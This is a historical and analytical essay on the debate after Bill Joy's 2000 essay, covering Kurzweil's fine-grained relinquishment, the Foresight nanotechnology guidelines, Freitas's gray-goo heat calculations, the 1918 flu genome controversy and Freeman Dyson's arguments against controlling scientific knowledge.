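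Some of Joy's fears came from Kurzweil's own work. Kurzweil recalled in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) that critics had faulted his first book for neglecting the dangers of technology, so he paid more attention to them in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the book he gave Joy at Lake Tahoe. In *Promise and Peril*, an article for *Interactive Week*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that people often cast him as the optimist opposite Joy, but that in many discussions he ended up defending Joy against speakers who thought the technologies impossible. He also defended Joy in print against Dertouzos, and against Gilder and Vigilante. He expected that routine biotechnology laboratories would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He thought self-replicating nanomachines were probably more than twenty years away, but in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000)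 he compared them to a cancer worse than the biological kind, because they would be physically stronger than living cells and might be more intelligent.

Kurzweil rejected only Joy's remedy. In a talk to nanotechnologists in November 2000, he called giving up broad areas of technology "unrealistic, unfeasible, not desirable, and basically totalitarian".

### Twenty thousand years of progress

In the same talk, Kurzweil described a recent panel at Harvard where a Nobel prizewinner had said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away and so nothing to worry about. Kurzweil had answered that this was a good estimate at the present rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so a hundred years' worth of progress would happen in the next 20 or 25 years. By the same reasoning, the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the year-2000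 rate.

That figure depends on how one counts. Suppose technology makes one year's worth of progress per year in 2000, and the rate doubles every ten years. The rate is then 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100.

- Counting each decade at its closing rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.
- Counting each decade at its opening rate gives 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 512) = 10,230 years.
- Letting the rate rise continuously gives (10 / ln 2) × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,760 years.

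Kurzweil's figure matches the most generous method, which applies the speed technology reaches at the end of a decade to the whole decade. With a continuous rise, which fits his own description better, the prizewinner's hundred years of progress would still take only about 30 years.

The doubling itself is harder to defend. Engineers can measure how many calculations a dollar buys, but nobody has a unit for technical progress as a whole, and cheaper chips do not bring an assembler closer at the same rate. Kurzweil had a good answer to people who assumed progress would continue at its current pace, but he had not shown whether or when anyone could build a self-replicating nanomachine.

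If Kurzweil was right about acceleration, his remedy would also become harder to carry out. By 2050 technology would be advancing 32 times as fast as in 2000. If a committee then took five years to agree on a rule, technology would meanwhile advance by at least 160 years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate. Engineers might develop defences faster too, but legislatures would not necessarily speed up.

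### What Kurzweil would give up

Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better treatments for AIDS. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that researchers were cancelling new treatments because somebody might misuse the same methods. He thought giving up technical progress would be "economic suicide" for companies and countries. Like the libertarians, he expected forbidden research to continue underground.

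Kurzweil thought nanotechnology was the result of thousands of projects, each making something slightly smaller, rather than a single field that people could stop. By his figures, technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, the smallest features on a computer chip, about 180 nanometres in 2000, would measure about 32 nanometres by 2010 and 6 by 2020, even if nobody set out to do nanotechnology.

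This argument is persuasive about small technology in general, but Joy was afraid of machines that copy themselves, and a transistor six nanometres wide cannot make another transistor. Somebody would have to set out to build a replicator, and a rule could forbid that without affecting the chip industry. The economic argument is also weak for replicators, because there is no market for a machine that would consume the biosphere.

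Kurzweil, like Joy, quoted Kaczynski, but chose the passage describing technology as a single system, in which medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. He agreed that the benefits and risks were deeply entangled, but thought Kaczynski was wrong about which were greater. Kurzweil's remedy makes sense only if particular designs are easier to separate from the rest of technology than whole sciences are. That is plausible, because developing gene therapy requires molecular biology but doesn't require publishing instructions for making a deadly pathogen.

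Kurzweil said he and Joy disagreed about "granularity", or how finely to divide technology before deciding what to give up. Kaczynski wanted to give up all of it, and Kurzweil understood Joy to want to give up whole fields. Kurzweil wanted to give up specific dangerous designs and practices while the wider field continued, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. In his letter to *Wired*, quoted in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, he admitted that this alone would not solve the problem, but thought it would give people more time to develop defences. The novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in the same issue that granularity was "a nice way to think about all this", and suggested that there might also be categories or levels of relinquishment. In the same letter, Vinge warned against any relinquishment that requires unrelinquished technology to enforce it.

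Joy and Kurzweil sounded further apart in public. In 2000 they took part in a debate at Carnegie Mellon University with David Gelernter, the computer scientist whom Kaczynski had injured. According to a newspaper report that the Foresight Institute quoted, Joy said that society needed to place some limits on the information individuals could obtain. Kurzweil replied that preventing the disaster Joy feared would mean stopping basically all technological development, which would probably take militaristic state control. But limiting access to some information is much less drastic than stopping all development. At another conference that year, Joy said that he was calling for common sense and that people had misread him as wanting to ban some kinds of research.

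Kurzweil's plan also gave the state considerable power. He wanted regulators to oversee the technologies and wanted police to use computer-assisted surveillance. He pointed out that intelligence agencies already used software to pick out words in telephone calls, and he expected balancing privacy and protection to be a profound challenge. Postrel's objection to searching every garage and basement therefore applies to part of Kurzweil's plan as well as to Joy's.

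### The Foresight guidelines

Kurzweil took his examples of fine-grained relinquishment from nanotechnologists. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and a sister organisation brought a dozen people to Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. The participants included Drexler, Ralph Merkle, Christine Peterson and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. The meeting took place more than a year before Joy's essay appeared, which supports More's complaint that Joy had overlooked earlier work. The group modelled its guidelines on the rules for recombinant DNA that the National Institutes of Health introduced in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories had followed voluntarily.

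Joy helped to revise the draft. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* pictures him among the participants, along with Drexler and Merkle. According to the Foresight Institute, he made several constructive suggestions at a workshop session in May, including that developers should have to carry insurance. Insurers would charge careless laboratories more, so laboratories would save money by being careful. This could work well for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could pay for a disaster that killed everyone, and a company would have little reason to buy more cover than its assets were worth.

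Joy was less friendly in print a few weeks later. Merkle told the Foresight Institute's news site that an article in *Nature* on 15 June ended with Joy calling Drexler "naive" about the dangers of nanotechnology. The charge was strange, because Drexler had warned of gray goo in 1986. It is fairer as a criticism of his confidence in defences, since Joy thought an active shield might itself attack the biosphere.

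The first public version of the guidelines had come out the day before, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Its main rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Developers would also:

- make devices depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature;
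- program devices to stop working after a certain date;
- keep a record of what their replicating systems produced;
- encrypt any instructions that a device carried for making itself.

The last rule would prevent evolution as well as theft. An organism can evolve because a small copying error often leaves it with genes that still work. If a machine's instructions are encrypted so that one error scrambles all of them, a mutant machine has no usable plan and cannot reproduce. Kurzweil went further than the guidelines and favoured banning any replicator that carries its own instructions. Freitas and Merkle (2004), however, report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious".

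The guidelines were voluntary, and the group did not endorse a treaty. Its members argued that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. But that argument is even stronger against voluntary rules, which more people would ignore. The guidelines make more sense as protection against accidents, because a company that doesn't want to cause harm has good reason to follow them. James Von Ehr, who ran the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wanted agencies to require a pledge to follow the guidelines before funding advanced research. That would have given the rules some force over anyone who needed a grant, but not over terrorists.

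### Replicators that carry no instructions

Kurzweil's other example was Merkle's broadcast architecture, a design in which replicators have to receive their instructions from outside. Living things and Drexler's original assembler carry a complete set of plans, so each copy can make more copies wherever it finds fuel and materials. Drexler had suggested in 1992 that molecular machines could work from broadcast instructions, and Merkle (1995), in *Self Replicating Systems and Low Cost Manufacturing*, applied the idea to replicators. As Freitas and Merkle explain it, the design works as follows:

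1. Engineers separate the constructor, which does the building, from the computer that holds the plans.
2. The computer stays outside, where people control it, and turns the plan into a long series of simple movements.
3. It broadcasts each movement to all the constructors at once, for example as pulses of pressure. One instruction might be to move an arm one nanometre to the left.
4. Every constructor makes the same movement. After enough movements each has finished a product, which may be another constructor.
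5. The new constructor has no plans either, so it can do nothing until the next broadcast. If the computer stops sending, all the constructors stop.

The constructors are also smaller and simpler than self-contained assemblers, because they need no memory for the plans and hardly any machinery for reading them. The safer design might therefore also be easier to build, which would give an honest developer little reason to prefer the dangerous one. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) wrote that nanotechnologists had found gray goo much harder to design than they first imagined, and that in half a century nobody had managed to build even the self-replicating machine that the mathematician John von Neumann described.

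Kurzweil wrote that the broadcast architecture was impossible in biology, whereas Freitas and Merkle wrote that living cells already use it. Both claims are correct in a sense. In plant and animal cells, the nucleus sends out messenger molecules, and up to ten million ribosomes follow them to make proteins and cannot work without them. But when a cell divides, it copies its plans along with everything else, so each new cell can carry on alone. The design is safe only if the computer with the plans is not copied. Bacteria and viruses copy their own plans, so the design could not protect anyone from the engineered diseases that Kurzweil expected first. He hoped engineers would eventually replace the DNA in living cells with nanomachines that took their codes from a secure server, but that was a much more distant prospect than an engineered plague.

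Mike Linksvayer pointed out another weakness to the Extropians' mailing list in April 2000. If nanomachines follow broadcast instructions, someone who finds a security flaw can broadcast bad ones. Billy Brown answered in *RE: Hofstadter Symposium* that there would be far fewer control systems than machines, so engineers could afford to make each one more reliable. This is a fair answer to random faults, but an intruder who took over one central computer would control every machine that took instructions from it.

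The larger problem, which Freitas and Merkle conceded, is that a safe kind of nanotechnology does not stop somebody from building a dangerous kind. Drexler came to a similar view, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing with molecular machines did not require free-living replicators, and that governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous one.

### Waste heat and warning time

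Robert Freitas, a scientist at Zyvex, calculated what would happen if somebody released a dangerous replicator anyway. His paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), defined "ecophagy" as the eating of the biosphere. The Foresight Institute recommended the paper to people coming to the spring gathering that Joy attended. Freitas estimated that the smallest machine capable of ecophagy would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. About 109 doublings, taking roughly three hours, would then turn the carbon in all living things into machines.

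But the machines would give off heat as they worked. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms up, so each rise in temperature corresponds to a certain amount of extra heat per second. Replicators that released more than this would make the planet hotter still, and people would notice them sooner. Freitas worked out the shortest time the last doubling could take without exceeding a given temperature. The answer depends on how much energy the machines waste for each kilogram they build:

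| Rise in the Earth's temperature | 100 megajoules per kg | 10 megajoules per kg | 0.1 megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92°C, when water boils | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas thought 100 megajoules the most likely figure, and he considered about 4°C the smallest temperature rise that climate scientists would detect immediately. He concluded that gray goo would need about 20 months to finish if it was to avoid immediate detection, which would leave plenty of time to respond. Those 20 months cover only the last doubling. By his own rule, the earlier doublings that heat would slow down would take about another 20 months.

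However, the 20 months are inconsistent with another of Freitas's figures. He assumed that the last doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, but he also calculated that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules, and the last doubling consumes only half of it. Machines powered by the biomass they consumed could therefore release at most a tenth of the heat he assumed. With that correction, the last doubling would take about two months and the whole slow phase about four, which would be a much shorter but still useful warning.

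Hal Finney, who had criticised Joy's essay in March, was not satisfied with the paper either. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to the debate, but thought it absurd to suppose that replicators could destroy the biosphere without anyone noticing until the temperature rose, since people would notice the loss of New York. He also asked why the replicators would need so much more energy than plants, which use 38 megajoules per kilogram. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, a scenario that lasted seven months in the paper would take about three weeks. Finney's main objection was that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and assumed that defence would follow.

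Freitas's example of airborne replicators, "gray dust", shows how little warning detection might give. These machines would live on sunlight and carbon dioxide and keep doubling in number until they blocked out the sun. Existing instruments would detect them when they blocked one percent of it, about three and a half hours before they blocked all of it. Freitas hoped for detectors a million times as sensitive, which could find the dust at a hundred-millionth of its final number, but because the growth is exponential, they would lengthen the warning only to about 14 hours. As a defence, he proposed that robots drag a net of fine fibres through the whole atmosphere, a sweep that would take 24 hours. He expected the robots to catch up eventually, because the dust could not keep multiplying exponentially once it had used up the sunlight.

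Freitas imagined about 10²¹ tiny robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell once a year to guard against a deliberate attack. Finney doubted that anyone could build such a system in time. It would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet the attackers in Freitas's scenario had machines less efficient than a plant. The system would also fail Vinge's test, because it would police replicators with a worldwide fleet of nanorobots that nobody else could be allowed to control. Freitas and Merkle quote Joy as saying late in 2000 that such a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

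Freitas's recommendations were closer to Joy's than his reassuring conclusion suggests. He called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-living artificial replicators, though not on biological research or computer simulations. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research programme on defences. Joy also seemed to come some way towards this position, saying in late 2003 that the technologies would not stop themselves, so people should do what they could "to give the good guys a head start".

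### Drawing the line

By 2004 Kurzweil, Freitas, Merkle and Drexler all wanted to forbid the free-living nanomachines that Joy had feared, but they had not settled who would decide which machines counted as free-living. The people who met in Monterey mostly wanted molecular nanotechnology to succeed, and they drew the line narrowly. Others wanted broader limits. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, wrote that Joy's essay had introduced many watchdog groups to these dangers, and that one of them, ETC, had called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. The Extropian who reported on the letters to *Wired* had predicted that every interest group would learn to phrase its demands as relinquishment, and had wondered what Greenpeace or the Moral Majority would want people to relinquish next.

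Fine-grained relinquishment would sacrifice far fewer benefits than Joy's remedy, but its narrower rules would also be harder to enforce. An inspector enforcing a ban on all assemblers would only have to find one to establish a violation. If the law banned only assemblers that carry their own instructions, the inspector would also have to understand the design, and the owner might be able to convert a legal machine into an illegal one after the inspector left.

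Freitas and Merkle replied that governments already sort technologies by risk. Anyone can fly a kite, pilots need a licence, and only a few countries have intercontinental missiles. Such distinctions are normal, but governments drew many of them after accidents had shown where the danger lay, and after an accident with a replicator it might be too late to restrict the technology.

The background paper for a U.S. House Science Committee hearing on 9 April 2003 cited Joy's article. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil repeated that nanotechnology was not a single field that people could simply relinquish. He and Peterson then advised on the wording of the House's nanotechnology bill. The House version called for a study of whether standards or guidelines were needed for self-replicating machines, their release into nature and defences against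 them. The law that President Bush signed that December kept a study of this kind and also ordered one on whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. Congress therefore sought advice on the limits that Kurzweil's remedy required, but did not set any.

### Computer viruses as a test of defence

Kurzweil supported his confidence in defences with one real case, the computer virus. When this new kind of self-replicator appeared, many people feared that it would eventually destroy computer networks. Instead, programmers developed what he called an immune system. He put the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks.

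This is good evidence that replicators do not automatically defeat defenders. But antivirus software mostly relied on a virus infecting some machines first. A company obtained a sample from one of them, worked out how to recognise the virus, and sent its customers an update. In May 2000, five months before Kurzweil's article, a worm called ILOVEYOU spread by email to millions of computers before most of them were protected. Their owners could clean the machines and restore lost files from backups. A new disease would also infect people before anyone had a vaccine, but any deaths it caused would be irreversible.

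Kurzweil expected this objection and used it to support his case. He argued that because computer viruses seldom kill anyone, more people are willing to release them, and society responds far less intensely than it would to something lethal. He was probably right on both points, and the number of attackers matters a great deal. If a defence stops 99.9 percent of attacks and there are 1,000 attacks a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent. If the horror of mass killing deters nearly everyone and leaves only ten attacks a year, the annual chance falls to one percent. But over a century, ten attacks a year add up to 1,000, so the chance is again 63 percent. A society can tolerate that risk if each failure destroys some files, but not if a single failure could destroy the society itself.

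Kurzweil's figure for damage has the same limitation, because an average over past viruses is a poor guide to the worst possible one. His analogy is more useful for diseases or machines that people could still contain after they began to spread. For those, he had good reason to want faster detection, faster vaccines and teams ready to respond, even if, as Joy argued, no defence can be perfect.

Freitas and Merkle drew a gloomier lesson from computer viruses. They described skilled programmers who published viruses without releasing them, and teenagers with little skill who downloaded the code and released it. The number of people able to copy a dangerous replicator may therefore matter more than the number able to design one. Even responsible designers who would never release a replicator could do harm by publishing their work.

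### The 1918 influenza genome

Joy and Kurzweil eventually agreed that the genome of the 1918 influenza virus should not have been published. In October 2005 American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the Department of Health and Human Services made its complete genome public in an online database. Kurzweil called almost at once for the government to remove it, as reported in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005). On 17 October Kurzweil and Joy (2005) made the argument in *A recipe for destruction*, an opinion article in the *New York Times*.

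Kurzweil and Joy wanted limits on what scientists published about influenza, but did not ask them to stop studying it. An excerpt on the Politech mailing list shows that they thought researchers could publish particular findings without the whole genome, and perhaps share the genome with scientists who gave suitable assurances about security. They wanted scientific organisations to reach international agreements limiting such publications. They also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against natural and engineered viruses, according to Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*. In 2000 Joy had cited the original Manhattan Project as a warning about scientists who could not bring themselves to stop.

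The proposal was consistent with both men's earlier positions. Joy had wanted to limit the pursuit of certain knowledge, and the genome was a specific example. Kurzweil had wanted to give up specific practices while the wider field went on. His earlier examples had all concerned nanomachines that did not yet exist, but this proposal dealt with biology, where he thought the danger was closest. It also required much less surveillance than a ban on research, since government scientists and a public database held the genome.

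But the proposal came after the database had released the genome. Anyone could have copied it by then, and the government could not recall those copies. Such a rule has to apply before publication, so somebody has to judge the risk while the research is still under review. Publication also helped other laboratories, which could use the genome to look for dangerous features in new strains of influenza and to test vaccines and drugs. Before the work appeared, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel set up to advise on such research, reviewed it, weighed the risk that worried Joy and Kurzweil, and supported publication.

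## Freeman Dyson's case against controlling knowledge, 2000 to 2003

Joy and Kurzweil wanted scientists to keep the influenza genome out of public databases. Two years earlier, Freeman Dyson, a physicist and emeritus professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had argued that no authority should control what scientists try to find out, even when the knowledge is dangerous. He agreed with Joy that the dangers were real but trusted biologists to restrain themselves.

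Joy's *Wired* essay had already quoted Dyson from *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary about the atomic bomb, in which he admitted to feeling the "glitter" of nuclear weapons. He put some of the blame for the world's troubles on the "technical arrogance" of people who see what they can do with their minds. In the late 1950s he had helped design Orion, a spaceship to be propelled by nuclear explosions. But he had also worked on arms control. In the summer of 1963 he shared an office at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency with the biologist Matthew Meselson, whose later work he used as one of his main arguments against Joy.

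Brand had interviewed Dyson for *Wired* in 1998. Dyson's son, the historian George Dyson, also wrote to the magazine about Joy's essay. According to Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*, Freeman Dyson's institute invited Joy to lecture there in October 2000.

### The letter to *Wired*

Dyson first answered Joy in a short letter in Wired in July 2000. He wrote that the real dangers to human existence came from biotechnology, not nanotechnology. If anyone ever built a robot that could reproduce, he expected it to use the designs biologists were discovering, which were far more powerful and flexible. Two months earlier, Max More had ranked nanotechnology as the greater danger. Rich Gold, a research manager at Xerox's Palo Alto centre, agreed with Dyson in the same issue but wanted much stricter controls, with genetic engineering treated as about as dangerous as plutonium.

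In the rest of the letter, Dyson wrote that biologists had long taken the dangers of their work seriously. They had suspended some of their own DNA research in the 1970s, and strong laws governed experiments on human subjects. He thought the way to regulate technology was to build trust between people with opposing views, and that Joy's article was more likely to build distrust.

Larry Smarr, a computer scientist at the University of California at San Diego, drew a different lesson from the same episode. He wanted a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had worked out rules for gene splicing in 1975. He thought that a serious accident had been very unlikely and containment had been expensive, but that the public came to trust the scientists because they had discussed the danger and held back. If Smarr was right, Joy's article might have been a first step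 towards the same kind of trust, because it raised a public alarm. But Joy was in a more awkward position than the biologists who raised the alarm in the 1970s, because they were asking their own profession to stop, while he, a computer scientist, was asking geneticists to give up work that he did not do.

### Davos, January 2001

In January 2001 the World Economic Forum, an annual meeting of business leaders and officials in Davos, Switzerland, invited some scientists, writers and artists, and asked Joy and Dyson to debate whether technology was out of control. Dyson recalled in The New York Review of Books that Joy was taking an extreme precautionary position, and that the organisers asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian one to make the debate interesting. Nobody voted on who had won, and the two men remained friends. Although Dyson had argued the position at the organisers' request,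 he thought well enough of the argument to publish it two years later.

Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy at World Economic Forum* quotes an *International Herald Tribune* article about a seminar at the same meeting, possibly the same event. Joy urged scientists to renounce research that carried "a clear danger of extinction", and said ordinary people should at least get to vote on whether it continued. Most of the dozen famous scientists present disputed his pessimism and his case for limiting the search for truth. The article's writer thought a vote was impractical because voters knew too little and the science was changing too fast for them to catch up. The Foresight Institute's editor added that some countries developing technology do not let people vote.

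Laypeople had judged such a question before. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier gene-splicing experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of local citizens. The board questioned scientists on both sides for several months and recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. This answers the objection that voters cannot learn enough, but not the Foresight Institute's objection, because the council's decision did not bind Soviet scientists.

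### A thriller with bad physics

Dyson set out his full argument in "The Future Needs Us", a February 2003 review of Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*. In the novel, Julia, an executive at a struggling company, is developing nanorobots as a spying system for the US Army. She adds living bacteria so that the nanorobots can reproduce and evolve. When the Army withdraws its money, she tries to turn them into a medical product and tests them on herself. They take over her mind, and she releases a swarm into the desert.

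Dyson showed that the swarm could not work. The nanorobots are smaller than a red blood cell, yet they chase the hero as fast as he can run. Air resists small things much more strongly than large ones, and Dyson estimated that a flyer's top speed is roughly proportional to its length. By his generous estimate, a nanorobot could fly at most a tenth of an inch per second. An insect a centimetre long is about 1,250 times as long as a red blood cell, so the same rule gives it a top speed of about three metres per second, which is a running pace. A swarm that behaved like insects would therefore need machines as big as insects. Nanorobots would also receive too little sunlight to power their flight.

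Phronesis summarised Dyson's review for the technology site Slashdot in *Dyson On Grey Goo, Bioterrorism, and Censorship*, and some readers there defended Crichton. One pointed out that a single human cell is also slow, yet people can run. Nanorobots that gripped one another might likewise form wings or muscles. This is a fair point about machines made of many small parts, but it does not apply to a cloud of separate ones.

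Dyson nevertheless accepted Crichton's warning. He compared *Prey* to *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's 1957 novel in which radioactive fallout kills everyone on Earth. Shute got almost all the details wrong, but Dyson thought the novel had made the world understand that nuclear war means death. He took Crichton's message to be that irresponsible use of biological knowledge also means death, and he assumed this was true for the rest of the essay. The comparison shows that an inaccurate story can have a good effect, but it is not evidence that the danger exists. It also fits poorly with his 2000 letter, in which he complained that Joy's article would spread distrust, because he now hoped the world would listen to a thriller about a reckless company.

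Reason's *Be Afraid*, a review of the same novel, rejected both its warning and its science. The reviewer saw practically no evidence that people rush into misusing powerful technologies, and cited NASA's elaborate containment of astronauts returning from the Moon as one example of caution. But NASA took those measures against organisms nobody had ever found, so the example supports taking precautions before any proof of danger.

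### Precaution and balancing

Dyson distinguished two responses to a poorly understood danger. Under the precautionary principle, as he defined it, people must prohibit any action that carries a risk of major disaster, no matter what they give up by doing so. In the other view, which he called libertarian, every course has risks, including doing nothing, so people have to weigh risks against benefits and count the loss of freedom as one drawback of a ban.

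Suppose an experiment would save 5,000 lives on average but has one chance in 10,000 of starting an epidemic that kills ten million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so someone who balances risks against benefits would allow the experiment, and a strict believer in precaution would forbid it. If the epidemic could kill all six billion people, the expected loss would be 600,000 lives, and both would forbid it. Balancing therefore does not rule out relinquishment for the kind of disaster Joy had in mind. To rule it out, Dyson would have had to show that the chance was very small or the benefits very large, and he did not try to estimate either.

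Few people hold the precautionary principle in the form Dyson gave it. Under the best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not postpone "cost-effective" measures merely because the science is uncertain, so they can still consider costs. Dyson's version can also forbid both continuing research and stopping it, since stopping vaccine research, for example, could also lead to disaster.

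Dyson weighed social justice as well as freedom. White's *Dyson reconciles technology with social justice* reports a lecture at Amherst College in which Dyson called it ethically irresponsible to tolerate the gap between the world's rich and poor, and "intellectually reprehensible to abandon the possibilities of science". The poor had the most to gain from cheap biotechnology but would also have the least protection in an epidemic.

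### Joy's five proposals

To represent Joy's remedy fairly, Dyson quoted the programme that Joy had published in the *Washington Post*. It was much more definite than the *Wired* essay:

1. Scientists, technologists and corporate leaders would take a vow, like the Hippocratic oath, to avoid work on weapons of mass destruction, including potential ones.
2. An international body would examine the dangers and ethics of new technologies in public.
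3. Stricter liability would make companies responsible for the consequences of their work, and they would have to insure themselves.
4. International control would cover knowledge and technologies that have great potential but are too dangerous to sell.
5. People would relinquish knowledge and technologies so dangerous that "we judge it better that they never be available".

The fifth proposal asks for a judgement about what is better, so Joy was balancing too. He therefore does not fit Dyson's definition of the precautionary view. He also said that he, too, believed in pursuing knowledge. He and Dyson disagreed about the result of that balancing and about who should decide.

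Dyson attacked only the last two proposals, which he called censorship of scientific inquiry by national or international authorities. He did not discuss the first three, although an oath and a public examination of dangers resemble what he admired in the biologists. The charge of censorship was fair for the fourth proposal, but Joy had been hesitant about it. In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson in May 2000, Joy stopped short of proposing a body to oversee technology and the spread of ideas. By November, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Our changing face*, he was saying that people might have to rethink open access to information if it threatened them with extinction.

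The fourth proposal resembles a 1946 plan, which Joy described in his essay, to put nuclear materials and plants under an international agency. The Soviet Union refused, but that agency would have known what to guard. Unlike uranium, a gene sequence can be sent to a thousand laboratories within minutes. Control would have to come before publication, as with the influenza genome, so the new agency would have to supervise the research.

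The political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubted the fifth proposal for another reason. *Fukuyama on Bill Joy's relinquishment* (Molloy, 2001) reposted an interview in which Fukuyama said that renouncing science was extremely difficult, "beginning with the scientists themselves". If he was right, his point casts doubt on both Joy's oath and Dyson's confidence in self-restraint.

### The pause in gene splicing

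Dyson's main evidence for that confidence was the moratorium of the 1970s. As he told it, biologists discovered how to join pieces of DNA in 1975, and Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a halt to all such experiments. Biologists everywhere complied for ten months, while two international conferences drew up guidelines that set levels of containment for permitted experiments and forbade the most dangerous ones. Biologists adopted the guidelines voluntarily, and no serious health hazard arose in the next twenty-five years. Dyson called this a "shining example", the same phrase Joy had used for the American decision to give up biological weapons.

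Several of Dyson's details are wrong. Berg's laboratory joined DNA from different sources in 1972, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen put spliced DNA into bacteria in 1973. That year Singer and a colleague, Dieter Söll, asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate the hazards. Berg then led a committee that published its call for a pause in July 1974, and the Asilomar conference ended the pause about seven months later, in February 1975. Dyson's ten months would be right if counted from the committee's meeting in April 1974, but his letter to *Wired* had put the moratorium in 1975 and 1976, after it had ended.

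A larger mistake concerns what the biologists gave up. Berg's committee asked scientists to put off only two kinds of experiment, not all gene splicing: giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. It advised caution about splicing in other animal DNA. This was a temporary form of what Kurzweil later called fine-grained relinquishment.

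Dyson's best example of an alternative to relinquishment was itself a temporary relinquishment. The biologists stopped because of a danger that was still hypothetical, and they kept some experiments off limits after the pause ended. A reader on Slashdot argued that the episode supported prohibiting dangerous research in advance. Another replied, as Gilmore had in 2000, that a ban would leave everyone else unprepared.

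Dyson could answer that the biologists acted freely, and that he objected only to compulsion. This is true of the pause, but less true of the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health issued in June 1976. Following them was a condition of its grants, so a scientist who broke them could lose laboratory funding.

The moratorium also had advantages that Joy's proposals would lack. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the work. Their leaders knew one another, and several had signed the letter. Genentech, the first company built on gene splicing, was not founded until 1976. By 2000 thousands of companies and universities were using the method. The long absence of accidents may show only that the danger was always small, as Smarr believed. Biologists relaxed the guidelines within a few years for that reason. The episode is good evidence that scientists will pause for a few months when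 respected colleagues ask them to, but it cannot show that they would give up a valuable line of work permanently.

In January 2001, the month of the Davos debate, Australian scientists reported an accident of the kind Joy feared. *Re: Bill Joy again*, a newspaper article reposted by a member of the Extropians' list, describes how they tried to engineer a contraceptive vaccine for mice and instead made a disease that killed them. The virus, a modified mousepox, never left the laboratory, so the containment that Dyson praised had worked. But rules that sort experiments by expected danger had missed this one because nobody expected it to be dangerous. Once the scientists published, others could try the same change in a virus that infects humans. Dyson's essay does not mention the case.

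### How governments banned biological weapons

Joy had treated the end of the American biological weapons programme as a model of relinquishment, but Dyson credited it to biologists. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all run such programmes during and after the Second World War, but Dyson wrote that biologists had never pushed for them as physicists had pushed for the bomb. The strongest opponent in the United States was Meselson, a friend and neighbour of Henry Kissinger. When Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser, Meselson persuaded him, and he in turn persuaded Nixon, that the weapons endangered the United States more than they endangered any enemy. Meselson argued that terrorists could plausibly get hold of them, and that it was hard to imagine when the country would want to use them.

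Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would destroy its stockpile of biological weapons, which he could do without a treaty or a Senate vote. He kept research on defences. He could also give up the weapons because the country had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. A company that gives up a promising medicine, by contrast, may have no substitute.

Dyson wrote that Britain then quickly followed, but it had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s and had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty to cover both chemical and biological weapons, and agreed to separate them only in 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful purpose. It does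 not ban knowledge of them, and a country may keep small amounts to test vaccines.

Dyson could therefore praise the treaty and oppose Joy's programme without contradicting himself. The treaty forbids making a weapon, while relinquishment, as Joy defined it, also limits the knowledge that might lead to one. Joy's favourite precedent supports only a ban on making weapons.

Dyson acknowledged that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty on a large scale until 1991, and that Russia had never proved its programme was over. He still thought people were far better off with it, because the treaty gives other countries legal grounds to complain or take preventive action. Reynolds and Kopel had argued that the treaty encouraged Soviet cheating, but Dyson did not address this.

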